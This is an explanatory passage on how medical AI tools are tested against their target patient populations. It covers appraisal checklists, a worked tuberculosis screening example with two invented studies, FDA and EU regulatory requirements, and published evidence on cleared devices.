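One solution is to evaluate each use separately, which fits regulators' practice of starting from a stated intended use. GPT-4o had no definable target population, but AI Consult's was the patients whom clinical officers saw at Penda's clinics, at the moments when the officers entered their notes. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population*, similarly tested language models on sorting messages by urgency for patients with Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. Results from one use do not automatically apply to another, even with the same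 underlying model.

For open-ended use, developers could report error rates by type of question, urgency, language and kind of user. A health service could then weight those rates by how often it receives each kind of message. As in UK Biobank, weighting would not reveal differences within a group, such as real urgent messages being harder to recognise than those written for a test. The service could check for that by testing the model on a few hundred of its own urgent messages, chosen at random and including those whose senders did not realise they were urgent.

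## What appraisal tools and regulators ask, and what cleared devices show

A health service that can't test a tool on its own patients has to judge other people's studies. Researchers have written checklists for this, and regulators make a similar judgment before a company may sell a tool.

### PROBAST+AI

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) replaced PROBAST, the 2019 checklist that Roberts and colleagues used on the Covid-19 detectors. The new version applies to any clinical prediction model, whether a simple regression or a deep network. It has 34 questions, 16 about how developers built the model and 18 about how researchers tested it. Both parts cover the participants and data sources, the model's inputs, the outcome and the analysis.

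An assessor rates a model's development for quality and its testing for risk of bias. Moons and colleagues reason that building a model doesn't estimate anything, so the work can be good or poor but not biased. Developers also build a model only once, while researchers can test it many times. Whether a test gives a trustworthy estimate therefore depends on how carefully researchers ran it, however well or badly the model was built. If developers train a model on a convenience sample, a later test in the right patients can still have a low risk of bias.

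Both parts ask the same three questions about participants and data sources:

1. Did the researchers use appropriate data sources?
2. Did they use an appropriate study design?
3. Did the inclusions and exclusions produce a representative dataset?

The assessor answers each question on a scale from yes to no, or records that the study gives no information, and then rates the group of questions as low, high or unclear risk. A single "no" does not require a high rating. Other questions in the checklist cover other problems from the clinical cases. One is whether each input would be available when clinicians use the model. The first Epic sepsis model would fail this question because it used antibiotic orders. Another is whether information from the training data leaked into the test data, as happened when Covid-19 researchers merged overlapping datasets.

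Assessors rate applicability separately from risk of bias, based on whether the participants, inputs and outcome match the use they have in mind. Two hospitals can therefore agree that a study has a low risk of bias but disagree about whether it applies to them.

### Two invented studies

A health service plans to send X-ray vans to villages and use a program to screen adults without symptoms for tuberculosis. The service finds two studies of the program.

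The repository study used 600 images from a public archive, all of adults without symptoms who were X-rayed in vans like the service's own. But the curators kept equal numbers of people with and without tuberculosis, and they discarded every image on which two radiologists disagreed. Sensitivity was 95% and specificity was 96%.

The other study enrolled 1,500 consecutive adults who came to a city hospital's chest clinic with a cough of at least two weeks. Every patient had a laboratory test for tuberculosis. Sensitivity was 86% and specificity 75%.

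| PROBAST+AI item | Repository study | Consecutive study |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate data sources | Probably yes | Yes |
| Appropriate study design | Probably no | Yes |
| Representative dataset | No | Yes, for the clinic's patients |
| Risk of bias from participants | High | Low |
| Concern about applicability to the vans | Low | High |
| Concern about applicability to a hospital chest clinic | High | Low |

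The repository study covers the right kind of people but overestimates specificity. Suppose the curators discarded a tenth of the images from people without tuberculosis, and the program would wrongly flag half of those. Specificity across all the images would then be 0.9 × 96% + 0.1 × 50% = 91.4%. Among 10,000 people without tuberculosis, the vans would produce 860 false alarms, not the 400 expected from the study's specificity of 96%.

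The consecutive study's accuracy estimates are trustworthy for patients with a long cough, but not for the people screened in the vans. Patients with a long cough tend to have more advanced tuberculosis than people without symptoms, and more of them have other lung diseases. So in the vans, sensitivity would probably be lower than 86% and specificity higher than 75%, but the study can't show by how much.

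Researchers could remedy the problem in the repository study by recovering the discarded images and running the program on them. Nothing similar would make the consecutive study apply to the vans, and reweighting wouldn't help, because the study includes nobody without symptoms. Many convenience samples would have both problems, for example one that compared hospital patients who had severe tuberculosis with healthy volunteers.

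### What authors have to report

An assessor can answer these questions only if the paper describes its patients. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and co-authors, 2025) adds 18 new or modified items to STARD, a 2015 checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy. TRIPOD+AI (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers studies of prediction models. The STANDING Together recommendations, also from 2024, are for people who release or use health datasets.

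| | STARD 2015 and STARD-AI | TRIPOD+AI | STANDING Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data source | Where and when the data originated, and how the researchers handled the dataset | The source of each dataset and how representative it is | Why the dataset exists and how its creators collected it |
| Eligibility | Criteria, and whether patients formed a consecutive, random or convenience series | Criteria, settings and number of centres | How people came to be in the dataset |
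| Patient flow | A diagram from eligible patients to final analysis | Numbers of participants, with and without the outcome | What data are missing, and why |
| Missing groups | Patients' characteristics, severity of disease and alternative diagnoses | Characteristics in each dataset, and differences between development and test data | Groups that are absent or underrepresented |

Reporting a flaw does not remove it. Even if the repository study described the discarded images in full, the program would still have a specificity of 91.4% in the vans and 96% in the paper. A good description does let readers judge the likely direction of the error. If it gives the numbers of people with and without tuberculosis in the original archive, readers can also correct the predictive value, which came from a test set with equal numbers of each. But they can't calculate results for images that nobody ran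 through the program. A general remark that the sample "may not be representative" doesn't even show whether the published accuracy is too high or too low.

### What the FDA expects of test data

In the United States, software intended for diagnosis or treatment is usually a medical device. The FDA clears most AI devices through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Showing equivalence doesn't always require a new clinical study.

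The binding rules about test patients depend on the type of device. For several kinds of software that detect or triage disease on radiology images, federal regulations require a test set with enough cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each, for the intended-use population and imaging equipment. Examples are patients with a second disease and images from a particular kind of scanner. Because the rule concerns subgroup coverage, a manufacturer can meet it with stored scans and added cases, without enrolling patients consecutively. For retinal software such as IDx-DR, the regulations also require clinical testing under the expected conditions of use.

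The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 recommends that manufacturers keep test data independent of development data, explain how the test patients represent the intended-use population, and report performance by subgroup. The relevant characteristics include age, sex, race, disease severity, clinical site and equipment. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency has made finalising this guidance a top priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Even when final, the guidance will be a recommendation, but a manufacturer that departs from it will have to convince the FDA in another way.

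Rules for generative AI are at an earlier stage. In August, FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards. Two factors in the proposed framework are how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be.

Some decision support falls outside FDA review altogether. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software is exempt if it meets four conditions:

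1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests or monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption, saying it did not intend to enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exemption's other conditions.

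The programs that read skin photographs, retinal images and mammograms fail the first condition, and a chatbot that advises patients fails the third. A program like AI Consult, which advises clinicians, might qualify in the United States if clinicians could check its reasoning. The FDA would then not check before release which patients it was tested on, so a clinic would have to ask.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

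European law comes closer to requiring a target-population sample. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Their training, validation (including tuning) and testing data must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". The data must have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used and, as far as the intended purpose requires, reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting. Manufacturers must also look for biases and gaps in the data.

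The article doesn't mention consecutive or random enrolment or define "sufficiently", and it allows a combination of datasets to meet the requirement. Technical standards should supply the detail, and the law presumes that a company following a published standard meets the requirements that standard covers. However, European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and had published only one of the standards, on quality management, by the time of the update.

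Article 10 does not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, delayed the high-risk requirements for devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. If a manufacturer puts a device on the market before then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. A tool tested only on a convenience sample could therefore stay on sale for years after the deadline. The regulation also requires the Commission to specify by August 2027 where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission can then limit the corresponding duties under the AI Act, including those in Article 10.

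Manufacturers must follow the EU's Medical Device Regulation, or a parallel regulation for laboratory tests. The Medical Device Regulation requires them to support their claims with clinical data and to conduct any clinical investigation in an environment representative of normal use in the target patients. But a manufacturer can sometimes rely on existing data instead of a new investigation.

A pending reform could stop Article 10 of the AI Act from applying directly to medical devices. A Commission proposal from December 2025 would make the device regulations the main framework for medical AI by moving them from Section A to Section B of an annex to the Act, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Most of the Act's requirements, including Article 10, do not apply directly to products in Section B. The European Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that largely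 keeps the proposal (RAPS, *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). In November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that Parliament would vote on the reform in December. Parliament and the member governments still have to agree on a final text.

Manufacturers had sought the same move during negotiations over the 2026 regulation. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the industry's trade association MedTech Europe, gives the example of a company that makes cancer-detection software for pathologists. It says device law already requires the company to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, so a separate AI assessment would repeat the work without making patients safer. *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), from the campaign group Health Action International, replies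 that devices in Section B would keep the label "high-risk" but lose the obligations that should come with it. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations and so has a commercial interest in independent testing, also warns that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

Who is right depends on what the reform adds to device law, whose current rules on representative data are much less detailed than Article 10. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to Section B but also required the Commission to write matching AI requirements into machinery law by August 2028. A similar requirement for medical devices would resolve much of the campaigners' objection. Without one, manufacturers would avoid some duplicated paperwork, but device law would have no rule as specific as Article 10 about the patients in their test sets.

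### What the public record shows about cleared devices

For most devices, the FDA publishes a summary of the evidence behind its decision. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined summaries for 130 AI devices authorised between 2015 and 2020. Of these devices, 126 had been evaluated only on past records. The summaries reported no evaluation at more than one site for 93 devices, and mentioned performance in demographic subgroups for only 17. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) covered 692 devices authorised up to 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries gave the race or ethnicity of the test patients, and about four in five did not give their ages.

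*Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Coleman, 2026), a paper from the Paragon Health Institute, a US policy group, cites more recent figures from a 2025 study of 903 devices by Windecker and colleagues. About half of the device summaries reported a clinical performance study, and a quarter stated that no such study had been done.

The FDA sees more than it publishes, so a manufacturer may have collected details that the public summary omits. But hospitals usually have only the summary. If it gives neither the sites nor the patients' ages, they can't answer PROBAST+AI's question about representativeness and have to rate the risk of bias as unclear.

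Lunde (2026), in *PLOS Digital Health*, looked for evidence beyond the summaries by searching a trial registry and the medical literature. Of the 1,357 AI devices the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, the searches linked 34 (2.5%) to a registered prospective trial. Of those 34, 12 had posted results and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three devices had been tested on outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

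These percentages probably understate the evidence somewhat. The FDA's list can include several versions of one product. Some devices only sharpen a scan or measure an organ, so a trial measuring death rates would make little sense for them. The searches could also miss trials in other countries' registries, or trials that used a different product name. But even if the number of devices with a prospective trial were ten times as high, three quarters of the devices would still lack one.

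A prospective trial enrolls patients before the results are known, but those patients may not be representative. For example, the MIDAS skin-cancer study was prospective, but most of its patients were about to have a biopsy. The London comparison of eye-screening systems included every consecutive visit over two years, even though it used stored photographs. Some of the 1,323 devices without a registered trial may therefore have been tested well on stored records, and some of the 34 with one may not have been tested in the right patients. Lunde found that most of the studies were observational and had small, homogeneous groups of patients, and that they frequently excluded vulnerable people.

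Testing patient outcomes is a further step, because even accurate referrals help only the patients who reach a specialist.

Coleman also cites Lee and colleagues' 2025 study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which (6.3%) had been recalled. Devices with no reported clinical validation had more recalls per device. That fits the idea that weak testing lets faulty products reach the market, but it doesn't show that unrepresentative patient samples caused the faults. An ordinary software bug may lead to a recall, and companies that skip validation may be careless in other ways.

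### Testing before release or monitoring afterwards

Stricter testing before release makes patients wait for tools that might help them. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules, whether too strict or too lax, could delay access and discourage investment. Supporters of monitoring after release add that it covers a tool's real target population, including patients who would never join a study. Monitoring can also detect changes that no earlier study could have found, such as a new scanner or a software update.

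Coleman, writing as a policy advocate, accepts that devices often do worse on real patients than in testing, but opposes mandatory remedies such as outside certification or assessment of training data. This is partly because wealthy hospital systems could afford them more easily than rural ones, and partly because they don't show whether a device will work for a particular patient. Coleman's earlier *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* promoted monitoring after release. The 2026 paper instead proposes Digital Similarity Analysis, a voluntary check before each use in which software would compare the patient's image with those used to train and test the device. If the image was very different, the doctor could avoid the device, ask for a second opinion on its output, or give the output less weight.

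Such a check could help with patients missing from a convenience sample, such as a child whose X-ray goes to a program trained on adults. It would miss errors that arise when the sample and the clinic have the same kinds of patients in different proportions. In the earlier worked example, the repository contained every patient group found in the clinic, so a similarity check might flag no one, even though most of the tool's positive results in the clinic were false alarms.

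Monitoring has a different weakness, because missed cases are hard to find. Suppose a health service uses a tool on 50,000 people in its first year, and 500 of them have the disease. The tool flags 400 of the 500, along with 4,950 people who don't have the disease. The service soon learns about the false alarms, because doctors investigate everyone the tool flags. But the 100 missed patients are among the 44,650 people the tool cleared. If the service re-examines 1,000 of the cleared people at random, it will find about two missed cases, and the 95% interval for sensitivity will run from about 55% to 97%. The other missed patients will go untreated. Without a requirement for independent testing, a tool's weaknesses can go unnoticed for years, as they did with the first Epic sepsis model.

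The delay from testing in the target population also varies widely. The IDx-DR trial enrolled its participants in about seven months, and a screening programme that stores its images needs no recruitment. But for melanoma in general practice, a precise estimate of sensitivity would take many thousands of consecutive patients. A regulator could reasonably require a target-population sample in the first two situations and accept added melanoma cases in the third, if the benign lesions are a random sample of those that GPs see.

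After release, a service can have clinicians review the patients the tool clears until it has enough data to stop, as NHS dermatologists did for DERM. The review reduces the early savings in staff time, but it protects patients the tool misses and provides data that monitoring would otherwise lack.
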